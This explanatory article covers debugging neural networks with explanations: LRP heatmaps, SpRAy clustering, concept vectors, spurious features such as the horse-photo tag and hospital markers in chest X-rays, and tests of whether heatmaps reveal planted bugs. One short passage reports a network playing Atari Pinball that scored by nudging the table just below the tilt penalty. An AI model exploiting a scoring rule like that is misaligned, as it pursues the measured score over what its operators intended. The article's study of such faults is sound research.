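# Using explanations to debug deep networks: raising benchmark accuracy and correcting biases

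## What debugging with explanations means

Debugging with explanations means repairing a neural network by finding out which parts of an input, or which quantities inside the network, drive its output. If one of them should not affect the output, an engineer changes the network, its training or its data so that the output no longer depends on it. Early studies, around 2009, applied this approach to simple e-mail and text classifiers. Researchers now also apply it to medical image classifiers and large language models.

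The word "bug" comes from software and fits only loosely here, because usually no line of code is wrong. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) define a bug as any contamination in the learning or prediction process that makes a model predict incorrectly or learn associations that cause errors. They use "debugging" only for work that both finds a bug and fixes or reduces it.

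They describe debugging as a loop in which a person sees an explanation and responds to it, and the response is used to update the model. Their example is a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. Workers hired online looked at ten posts, with each word scored for its importance to the prediction, and marked the words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words from the training data, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process. The classifier did better on new text after each of three rounds. It was a simple model that counted words, so deleting a word from the data removed it from the model. Much of the difficulty in debugging a deep network arises because it has no such list of words to delete.

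### Networks, features and spurious features

A deep network consists of many layers of simple calculations. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixel values. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer gives a score for each class. A layer's outputs for a particular input are its activations, and each unit that produces one is a neuron. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many passes through labelled examples to reduce the errors on those examples, but nobody decides what the activations in the middle layers should represent.

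A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a colour, a texture or a topic. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) explains that neurons often don't match features one to one, because several neurons can respond to the same concept and one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often treat a feature as a direction. A layer with a thousand neurons defines a thousand-dimensional space in which each input is a point, and the point moves along the feature's direction as the property gets stronger. If the directions don't have to be at exact right angles, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. But such directions overlap, so a change along one can disturb others.

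Spurious features predict the label in the training data but have no valid connection with the task. Pahde and colleagues mention skin photographs in which band-aids appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so a network can learn to treat a band-aid as a sign that the lesion is harmless. They also cite networks for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that had learned to recognize which hospital system took the scan, because the disease was more common in some hospitals than in others.

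*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the usual statistical test, under which a correlation is causal if changing one variable also changes the other. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, but altering the tide would not make the night brighter. Training data alone rarely show whether a correlation is causal, so someone who knows the task has to judge. Some cases are hard to judge. For example, a dermatologist's pen mark on the skin has a medical meaning but does not affect whether the lesion is cancer.

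Researchers also call reliance on a spurious feature the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not. The horse had been responding to small changes in the questioner's posture.

### The kinds of explanation

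In this field, an explanation identifies which input parts, internal features or training examples drove a prediction. The most familiar kind is the heatmap, which scores every pixel or word by its contribution to the output. A heatmap shows which parts of the input mattered, but not which of their properties did. If the whole background scores highly, the cause could be its brightness, texture or colour.

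A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activations that separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it. To compute one, someone must already suspect that a particular concept, such as a band-aid or ruler, is a problem, and then collect inputs with and without it. Pahde and colleagues score other images by how far their activations lie along that direction, which helps them find more images with the same concept.

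A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A person then has to work out what each dictionary entry stands for. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the entries as candidate estimates of the original network's features. This caution matters when someone wants to delete an entry, because it may not match a feature the network uses.

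A counterfactual input is a copy of a real input, changed as little as possible to flip the network's answer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show one for a network that classifies faces as smiling or not. Darkening a watermark in the corner changes the answer to "smiling", even though the mouth stays the same.

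### Two aims that can conflict

People debug networks to raise benchmark accuracy or to correct a bias. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly when the test set has the same make-up as the training set. Correcting a bias means making the output stop depending on a feature that should not matter, such as a watermark or a person's gender. Correcting a bias does not necessarily raise benchmark accuracy, as Delzer and Bender show with a set of synthetic images named Squares.

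Each Squares image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains a small red square at a random position on a plain background, with some noise added. The network has to classify the square as dark or bright. Background brightness is irrelevant to this task, but it is a strong clue to the answer in the training data, because 98% of the dark squares are on a bright background and 98% of the bright squares are on a dark one. Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 800 of these images and kept the version with the highest accuracy on a validation set of another 200.

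The validation set has the same imbalance. Its images fall into four groups of 98, 2, 2 and 98 when sorted by square and background. A group is the set of examples that share both a class label and the presence or absence of the spurious feature. For the chosen network, Delzer and Bender report a benchmark accuracy of 97.5%, an average group accuracy of 49.7% (the unweighted mean of the four groups' accuracies) and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The counts of correct answers below are reconstructed from those three percentages.

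| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark square, bright background | 98 | 97 | 99.0% |
| Dark square, dark background | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Bright square, bright background | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Bright square, dark background | 98 | 98 | 100% |
| All images | 200 | 195 | 97.5% |

An accuracy of 97.5% means five errors in 200 images. A single correct answer in either small group would have raised the average group accuracy above 60%, so the network must have got all four of those images wrong. The fifth error is among the other 196 images. I placed it in the first row as a guess, but it could equally belong in the last.

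A rule based only on the background would get 196 of the 200 right, so the network's score is about what one would expect if the square had no effect. On a balanced test set, with 400 images in each group, the network scored 51.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In its worst group it scored 1.8%, or about seven images. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 16 exceptions to the pattern, but only because it had memorised them.

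Suppose someone repaired this network so that it got all four exceptions in the validation set right but made six new errors among the other 196 images. Benchmark accuracy would fall from 97.5% to 96.5%, while average group accuracy would rise from 49.7% to about 98%. An engineer who kept whichever version had the higher validation accuracy would keep the unrepaired network.

Theory gives reasons to expect this clash outside synthetic data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a form of it for linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Their running example is a picture of a boat on a blue background. To measure how much the output depends on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, keep the background, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. If the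 output doesn't depend on the background, the covariance is zero.

Bombari and Mondelli then vary the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small during training. Without the penalty, the expected covariance is zero. Engineers add it because it often lowers the error on new data, but it also lets the correlated background influence the model's predictions. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty strength with the lowest error on data like the training set lies in a range where the covariance is positive and still rises as the penalty grows, so the model with the best score is biased to some degree.

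*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion with no noise in the data. In its smallest example, the target is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are legitimate features, and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂ for some fixed number α. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and the target is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

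Without *s*, that means a weight of 2 on *z*₁ and 0 on *z*₂, because the example holds no information about *z*₂. With *s* available, a weight of 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s* fits equally well and has a smaller sum of squares (1² + 1² = 2, against 2² = 4). But *s* contains α*z*₂, so the model has an effective weight of α on *z*₂, where the true weight is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, it is a better guess than 0, and deleting the spurious feature makes predictions worse. If α is below 0 or above 4, deleting it helps. The effect of deletion therefore depends on how *s* changes with *z*₂, which never varied in the training data.

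The same thing happened with photographs. Khani and Liang trained a small network on 1,000 pictures of celebrities to detect lipstick, with and without an extra input that recorded whether the person wore earrings. Dropping that input lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, who make up 3.4% of the photographs, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both, who make up 15.8%. The first group is so small that its gain has little effect on overall accuracy. By their figures, average accuracy across the four combinations of earrings and lipstick, weighted equally, rose from 73.3% to 77.6%. The earrings were presumably still visible in many of the pictures, so dropping the input did not remove all the information about them.

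Which number matters depends on where the network will be used. If band-aids will keep appearing beside harmless lesions, they are useful evidence on average, and a network that ignores them will be less accurate. But a network that relies on them is more likely to miss a melanoma with a band-aid beside it.

### Three grades of understanding

Explanations are supposed to help engineers by giving them some understanding of the network, but "understanding" can mean several things. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a review that compares the study of networks with the study of brains, names prediction, control and simplicity as common themes in neuroscientists' debates about what counts as understanding. For engineering, it suggests measuring understanding by an improved ability to fix existing systems or train better ones. That measure is too generous on its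 own, because a repair can work by luck or for a reason other than the one its maker had in mind. It helps to separate three grades of understanding.

The lowest level is knowing which part to change. The workers in the newsgroup experiment could point to words that should not count without needing a view about the rest of the model. For the Squares network, this level means knowing that the output depends on the brightness of the background and not, say, the position of the square.

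The middle grade is knowing why the change works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this as the main work of interpretability research, which is to find the structures and regularities that cause a prediction. There is a fair explanation for Squares. The background agreed with the label in 784 of 800 training images, the other 16 were few enough to memorise, and networks tend to pick up the simpler of two predictive features. If this is right, adding new images whose background disagrees with the label should help, and further training on the same 16 should do little. This fits the tiny gain that Delzer and Bender got from retraining the last layer on images the network had already memorised.

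Finding the component involved in an error does not explain why the error occurs. The *Multilevel Interpretability* review points out that altering one component may not fix the problem, because others can compensate. Different mechanisms can also produce the same behavior, and a component that matters for one set of inputs may be irrelevant for another.

The highest grade is being able to predict a change's other effects before measuring them. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) defines a steerable system as one whose behaviour people can modify in predictable ways with simple interventions. The current technique alters activations while the network runs. Levine calls it often brittle and unreliable, and expects that a better understanding of how networks represent concepts would improve it.

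A repair can also succeed without any of the three. An engineer who knows which images are the exceptions can retrain the network with more weight on them, without looking inside it.

Squares is about as favourable a case for the highest grade as one could build, because two numbers describe everything relevant in an image. Delzer and Bender could therefore generate images for a whole grid of square and background brightness and plot the network's answer at every point, which nobody can do for photographs or sentences. The line between "dark" and "bright" ran almost level across the plot, which means that the brightness of the square made almost no difference. Even so, they learned what each repair had done by drawing the plot again afterwards, and one method left an irregular boundary.

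## Finding a feature the network should not rely on

With real photographs, engineers look for suspect features using tools that each show only part of what a network relies on. The quickest is a heatmap of a single prediction. Comparing hundreds of heatmaps, testing one suspected concept, or going through every class in a dataset takes more work.

### Reading a single heatmap

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a common way to make a heatmap. It passes the network's score for a class backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of the score, called its relevance.

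Suppose that neuron *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, and that neuron *i* in the layer below contributed *z*ᵢⱼ to its activation, usually the activation of *i* times the weight of the connection. LRP gives neuron *i* the same fraction of *R*ⱼ as its fraction of the contributions, and then adds up what *i* receives from all the neurons above it:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

The fractions for each neuron *j* add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This conservation rule means that the pixel scores add up to the class score.

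A small example network has three input pixels. One shows part of a copyright tag and has the value 2. The other two show part of a horse and some grass, and each has the value 1. Neuron A computes 2 × tag + horse, which is 5. Neuron B computes horse + grass, which is 2. The score for "horse" is 2 × A + B, or 12, so A has a relevance of 10 and B has 2. The tag supplied four fifths of A's activation, so it gets 8 of A's 10 points of relevance.

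| Pixel | From neuron A | From neuron B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Horse | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Real networks also have negative weights, which can make the simple rule unstable. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4 to a neuron, the sum is only 1, so the rule assigns them 5 and −4 times the neuron's relevance. For a deep image network, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used a variant that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Here it would give the inputs 2 and −1 times the relevance. Both rules conserve the total but produce different heatmaps of the same prediction, so conservation alone does not make a heatmap correct.

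### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a deep network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and then on PASCAL VOC pictures. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures edge patterns in small patches of the image, summarises their statistics and feeds the result to a linear classifier.

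The two did about equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. But the highest scores in the deep network's heatmap were on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were in the lower left corner, on a small tag naming the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs came from the same online collection and had such a tag, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the benchmark.

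Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. This well-known example of a spurious feature is therefore about a Fisher vector classifier, not a deep network.

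They suggest two reasons for the difference, both plausible but conjectural. The Fisher vector classifier divides each picture into areas and keeps separate statistics for each area, which makes a mark in a fixed corner easy to pick up. The deep network had already learned from ImageNet's more varied pictures, which include sorrel horses and zebras.

Heatmaps can also show what a network ignores. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played the Atari game Pinball at above-human level, and found no relevance on the flippers in its heatmaps. The network had learned to steer the ball by nudging the table gently enough to avoid the game's tilt penalty. This scores well in the game, but a real pinball machine would tilt after a few such nudges, so whether the strategy is a fault depends on what the network is for.

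Reading heatmaps one at a time can miss faults. Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so someone could look at several heatmaps and see nothing highlighted in the corner. The deep network had its own fault, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

They found it with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of many images into groups. If a network recognises a class in several ways, its heatmaps should fall into several clusters, and a person can look at a few examples from each cluster instead of every image.

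Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a heatmap for every test image of a class and shrank each heatmap to a 20 by 20 grid of 400 numbers. They then built a similarity graph that links each heatmap to the ones most like it.

The next step, the spectral embedding, gives each image new coordinates based on those links. Suppose we assign a number to every image, square the difference between the numbers at the two ends of each link, and add up the squares. The sum is small if linked images have similar numbers. If the graph has two pieces with no links between them, we can assign 0 to one piece and 1 to the other, and the sum is zero. If a few links join the pieces, the best sum is a little above zero.

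Once we fix the overall size of the numbers, these smallest sums are the lowest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph, and the assignments that achieve them are its eigenvectors. Each image's entries in the first few eigenvectors are its new coordinates. A jump in the eigenvalues after the fourth one, for example, suggests four clusters. An ordinary clustering algorithm can then divide the images into clusters, and a two-dimensional map of the points helps people inspect the result.

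For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse heatmaps formed four clusters. One contained horses with riders, one contained hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and two contained the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Someone still had to decide which of these were legitimate, because the algorithm groups similar heatmaps without identifying which features the classifier should not use. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs instead of the heatmaps, they got groups with similar scenes and colours, and the tag did not stand out.

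The researchers already knew about the tag, so the horse result served as a check on SpRAy. They found something new in the deep network's heatmaps for aeroplanes, where a small cluster had high relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded wide ones by repeating the border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane.

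To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the images square in other ways, for example by cropping them or by filling the strips with mirrored content, sky blue, a random colour or noise. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, noise the most and sky blue the least. The effect was limited because the network still relied mostly on the aeroplane itself.

Comparing accuracies would not have been a good way to find out which classifier used hurdles, because both seemed to recognise horses more reliably when the picture had one. Only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps had relevance on the hurdle. The deep network's relevance was on the horse and the rider's knees, and it may have done better on pictures with hurdles because they tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump.

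### How well SpRAy recovers groups

Discovering that a spurious feature exists is easier than working out which images contain it, so many repair methods need group labels. Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could supply these labels. Most of their tests used sets of 1,000 images, and in each set the small groups had only 10 images.

Besides Squares, they used photographs of celebrities with an added watermark, usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. Another set paired hair colour with gender, and a third contained microscope images of tissue from two hospitals whose images differ slightly in colour. The table gives their results for the small groups in the most imbalanced version of each set. The numbers of correctly classified images are calculated from the percentages they report.

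| Spurious feature | Small group | True size | Images SpRAy put there | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Background brightness | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Watermark opacity | Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Watermark opacity | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Hospital colour | Cancer, hospital A | 10 | 11 | 8 |
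| Gender | Both small groups | 10 each | No usable labels | – |

SpRAy was nearly perfect for background brightness, but for bold watermarks on unsmiling faces, only 20% of the 30 images it selected belonged in the group. Giving those images extra weight in training would mostly add weight to ordinary examples.

Small group sizes only partly explain SpRAy's labeling errors. In a milder version of the tissue set, which had 250 images of healthy tissue from each hospital, SpRAy's labels for those two groups were still only 71.3% and 64.5% correct, compared with about 50% for guessing.

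Even these results needed a lot of human help. Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering algorithms, and almost none of the output was usable, though DBSCAN occasionally gave acceptable clusters. To get the labels in the table, they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the embedding. They also had to choose which layer of the network to take the relevance scores from. A middle layer worked best for background brightness, and a late one for most of the other features. Heatmaps that were easy to read did not reliably lead to good clusters, and on Squares some of the uglier ones worked very well.

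All of this was easier for Delzer and Bender than it would be for most users, because they knew which feature they had planted. They doubt that someone who didn't know could get the same results. But their test was harsh, because their watermark was on every picture and varied continuously from transparent to opaque, while the horse tag was present on a fifth of the horse pictures and absent from the rest.

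In some of its failures, SpRAy may have found other spurious features. A few of the tissue images had a black bar across part of the picture, and in this sample all of those images showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of by hospital colour. With the celebrities, it often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender. The bar had become a spurious feature, and background colour may have been another, but there were no labels to check them against. Finding the bar is useful to someone who wants to know what is wrong with a dataset, but it gets in the way of someone who needs labels for a particular feature.

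### Measuring sensitivity with a concept vector

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a feature can use a concept vector to measure how strongly the output responds to it. To find the vector, the engineer trains a linear classifier on a layer's activations to tell images with the feature from images without it. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

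The images should all come from the same class. If the tagged images are mostly horses and the others mostly cars, the classifier can separate them by class, and the vector then mixes "tag" with "horse".

Sensitivity is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move along the concept vector. The engineer computes it by taking the dot product of the vector and the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the gradient is (3, −1), and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, so a step of 0.1 along the vector raises the score by about 0.1.

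That number is reliable only if the vector is right, and a vector that separates two sets of images well can still point in the wrong direction. Suppose one neuron responds to both the tag and a picture's brightness, and a second responds only to brightness. The best way to detect the tag is to subtract the second neuron from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). But adding a tag to a picture changes only the first neuron, so the true direction is (1, 0).

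To avoid this problem, Pahde and colleagues proposed a vector that is the covariance between the activations and the labels, divided by the variance of the labels. With yes-or-no labels, this equals the average activation on pictures with the feature minus the average on pictures without it. In the example, the vector is (1, 0) if both sets of pictures are equally bright on average. Delzer and Bender found that these vectors usually worked better than a classifier's weights in their repairs.

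If the labels come from SpRAy, their errors carry over into the concept vector, and a small group with only eight training images provides few examples to average. The sensitivity also describes only the effect of small steps. If the score has levelled off, the sensitivity for an image can be near zero even though removing the feature completely would change the network's answer.

### Searching all of ImageNet

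SpRAy examines one class at a time, and concept vectors require someone to suspect a feature first. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes without a list of suspected features. They looked for what they call harmful spurious features, which alone can make a network predict a class when the object is absent.

In the last step of its calculation, the network that Neuhaus and colleagues studied multiplies each of 2,048 activations by a weight for the class and adds up the products to get the class score. For each class, they collected these products for the training images and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images differ most. Each component raises or lowers the class score by a definite amount. The method thus divides the score among components, much as LRP divides it among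 pixels.

For each class, they generated a picture for each of the 128 components that varied most. An algorithm started from plain grey and changed the pixels, within a limit, to make the component's contribution as large as possible. This works only with a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because with an ordinary network the picture is meaningless noise. They kept the 10 components whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently.

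A machine learning researcher then looked at each component's generated picture, the five training images with the highest contributions, and heatmaps for all six. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated picture showed mainly something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed that same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 components. A second person checked them and kept 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

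One of them was the bird feeder in the class "hummingbird". A feeder was visible in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs with a feeder and no hummingbird, and found many that their network and three ordinary ones all classified as hummingbirds. Some showed bees on a feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Similarly, photographs of graffiti were classified as "freight car" and photographs of eucalyptus leaves as "koala". The benchmark would not reveal most of these errors, because its test pictures rarely show a feeder without a bird.

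To measure the problem, they chose 100 of the features and collected 75 photographs for each, showing the feature without the object. They then measured the probability that a network gives a real test photograph of the class a higher class score than a photograph with only the spurious feature, averaged over the 100 classes. It was 0.63 for the network used in the search, so the photograph without the object scored higher in more than a third of the pairs. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L reached 0.803 and VOLO-D5 reached 0.882. Networks with additional training on a larger version of ImageNet did better, reaching up to 0.921, but still had the problem.

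Neuhaus and colleagues included a photograph in the set only if at least two of four networks got it wrong, so these figures do not measure how often such mistakes happen in normal use. The set does show that networks with different designs rely on many of the same spurious features, which suggests that the training photographs are the main cause.

The count of 322 depends on the method too. Other researchers had earlier searched single neurons using looser criteria and found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but they missed the bird feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues inspected only 10 components per class, and a person had to recognise something in the pictures, as is also necessary when inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder. A slight difference in contrast is harder to recognise than a feeder or a flag.

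### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

The pneumonia networks that detected which hospital took the X-ray are an example. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new X-rays from all three systems.

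The performance measure was the probability that an X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. It was 0.931 on the new Mount Sinai and NIH images together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. On the Indiana images it was 0.815.

A network can do better on the two hospitals together than on either one because knowing the hospital is enough to get most pairs right in the combined data. Over 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861.

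To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in those rates. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap of 0.258 with unequal rates is far too large to be chance. This experiment gives stronger evidence than a heatmap could, and it did not require knowing what in the image identified the hospital.

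A second network, trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left and right. Because these heatmaps come from a different network, they don't show that the pneumonia network relied on the token, although people sometimes read them that way.

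Covering the token would not have helped much. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Information about the image's source was spread over most of the picture, perhaps through differences in processing or compression. A heatmap draws attention to the most conspicuous marker, and an engineer who removes it may leave dozens of others.

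Training on X-rays from a single hospital may not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went back and looked at the images.

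## Testing an explanation before acting on it

An explanation can leave out a feature that the network uses, so the fault stays in place. It can also point to a feature that the network does not use, and an engineer may then spend weeks on a repair that changes nothing or damages something else. Both errors are hard to notice because nobody knows for certain what a real network relies on, so researchers have planted faults in networks and checked whether explanations reveal them.

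### Four planted bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of bug and tried 15 heatmap methods (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020). Seven of these methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes when a pixel changes. Two fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image. The other six, including two variants of LRP, pass the score back through the network under modified rules.

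One bug was a spurious feature. The researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then labelled 97% of pictures of empty sky or empty forest as the animal paired with that background, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that placed all relevance on the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the 15 explanation methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a looser comparison, but its target was partly made from the method's own heatmap of the background, so these high scores are less impressive.

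For another bug, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They compared heatmaps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two heatmaps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the heatmaps gave little sign of the error. This is not very surprising, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, and a network that has learned to label a particular dog as a bird may still rely on the pixels that show the dog.

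One test of explanation methods replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down. In this test, several methods that modify the backward pass, including guided backpropagation and one LRP variant, produced almost the same heatmap after the upper layers had become random.

The last bug was the wrong kind of input. Networks trained on handwritten digits, animals or ImageNet received pictures of clothing. Their gradient heatmaps looked fairly similar to those from a network trained on clothing, with an SSIM of 0.57 to 0.70, but the correlation between the two rankings of pixels by importance was almost exactly zero.

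### Why some heatmaps ignore the upper layers

Passing relevance back through one layer amounts to multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during this backward pass, and related methods also add up mainly positive contributions. Adebayo and colleagues connect their result to other researchers' proof that the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting list into a multiple of the same final list.

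To see how this happens, suppose each layer has two neurons. At each step down, a neuron's relevance is twice that of the neuron directly above it plus that of the other neuron in the layer above. The table shows how relevance changes from two opposite starting points.

| Steps down | All relevance starts on neuron 1 | All relevance starts on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
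| 2 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 14, 13 | 13, 14 |
| 4 | 41, 40 | 40, 41 |

After four steps, neuron 1 has 50.6% of the relevance in one case and 49.4% in the other. The two cases would look the same on a heatmap, although the upper layers had pointed to opposite neurons. When a method keeps negative values, contributions can cancel, so the difference doesn't necessarily fade.

The link between a feature and a class may be in the network's upper layers. An engineer who repaired the last layer and checked the result with guided backpropagation could see the same heatmap before and after the repair.

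### People judged the predictions

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's prediction and a heatmap for each, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings below are for three heatmap methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one).

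| Network | Did the heatmaps reveal the bug? | Median ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No bug | – | 4, 4, 3 |
| Spurious background | Mostly | 2, 2, 3 |
| Wrong training labels | No | 1, 2, 1 |
| Random top layer | Not with some methods | Testers rejected it |
| Unfamiliar breeds | Not to the eye | Testers rejected it |

Testers were most certain about the bugs that heatmaps revealed least well. When asked why, they mostly said that the predicted breeds were wrong. The heatmap added information only for the network with the spurious background. Most testers noticed that it highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended the network anyway.

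Using dog breeds may have made it easy for participants to rely on the network's predictions. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might behave differently on a task they know nothing about, where they could not spot a wrong answer. But a network that relies on a spurious feature usually gives right answers on data similar to its training data, so its predictions are of little help in finding the fault.

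### Features nobody suspects

In these tests the researchers knew which background to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether an explanation would alert someone who did not know what to look for, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. In each case they added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

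One experiment tested whether a network relied on a spurious signal by adding the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the class associated with the signal. The spurious score was the share of these images that the network then switched to that class. Networks scoring above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal, and networks scoring below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

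They then used SSIM to make three comparisons between heatmaps. The scores here are for the plain gradient on hand X-rays.

| What they compared | A bad sign if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying network's heatmap of an image with the signal, and a mask of the signal | Low | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Relying and normal networks' heatmaps of an image without the signal | High | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Relying and normal networks' heatmaps of an image with the signal | High | 0.51 | 0.48 |

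The heatmaps showed the tag reasonably well when the image contained one. They failed on the blur, scoring only 0.13 to 0.35 against the mask across all methods and tasks. A user who already suspected the blur would have had trouble confirming it from the heatmaps.

False alarms were common too. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, with the mask of the tag. For dog breeds, the gradient heatmaps of the normal networks matched the mask better (0.76) than those of the networks that relied on the tag (0.71). Many heatmaps highlight sharp, high-contrast objects such as the tag, whether or not they affect the network's answer.

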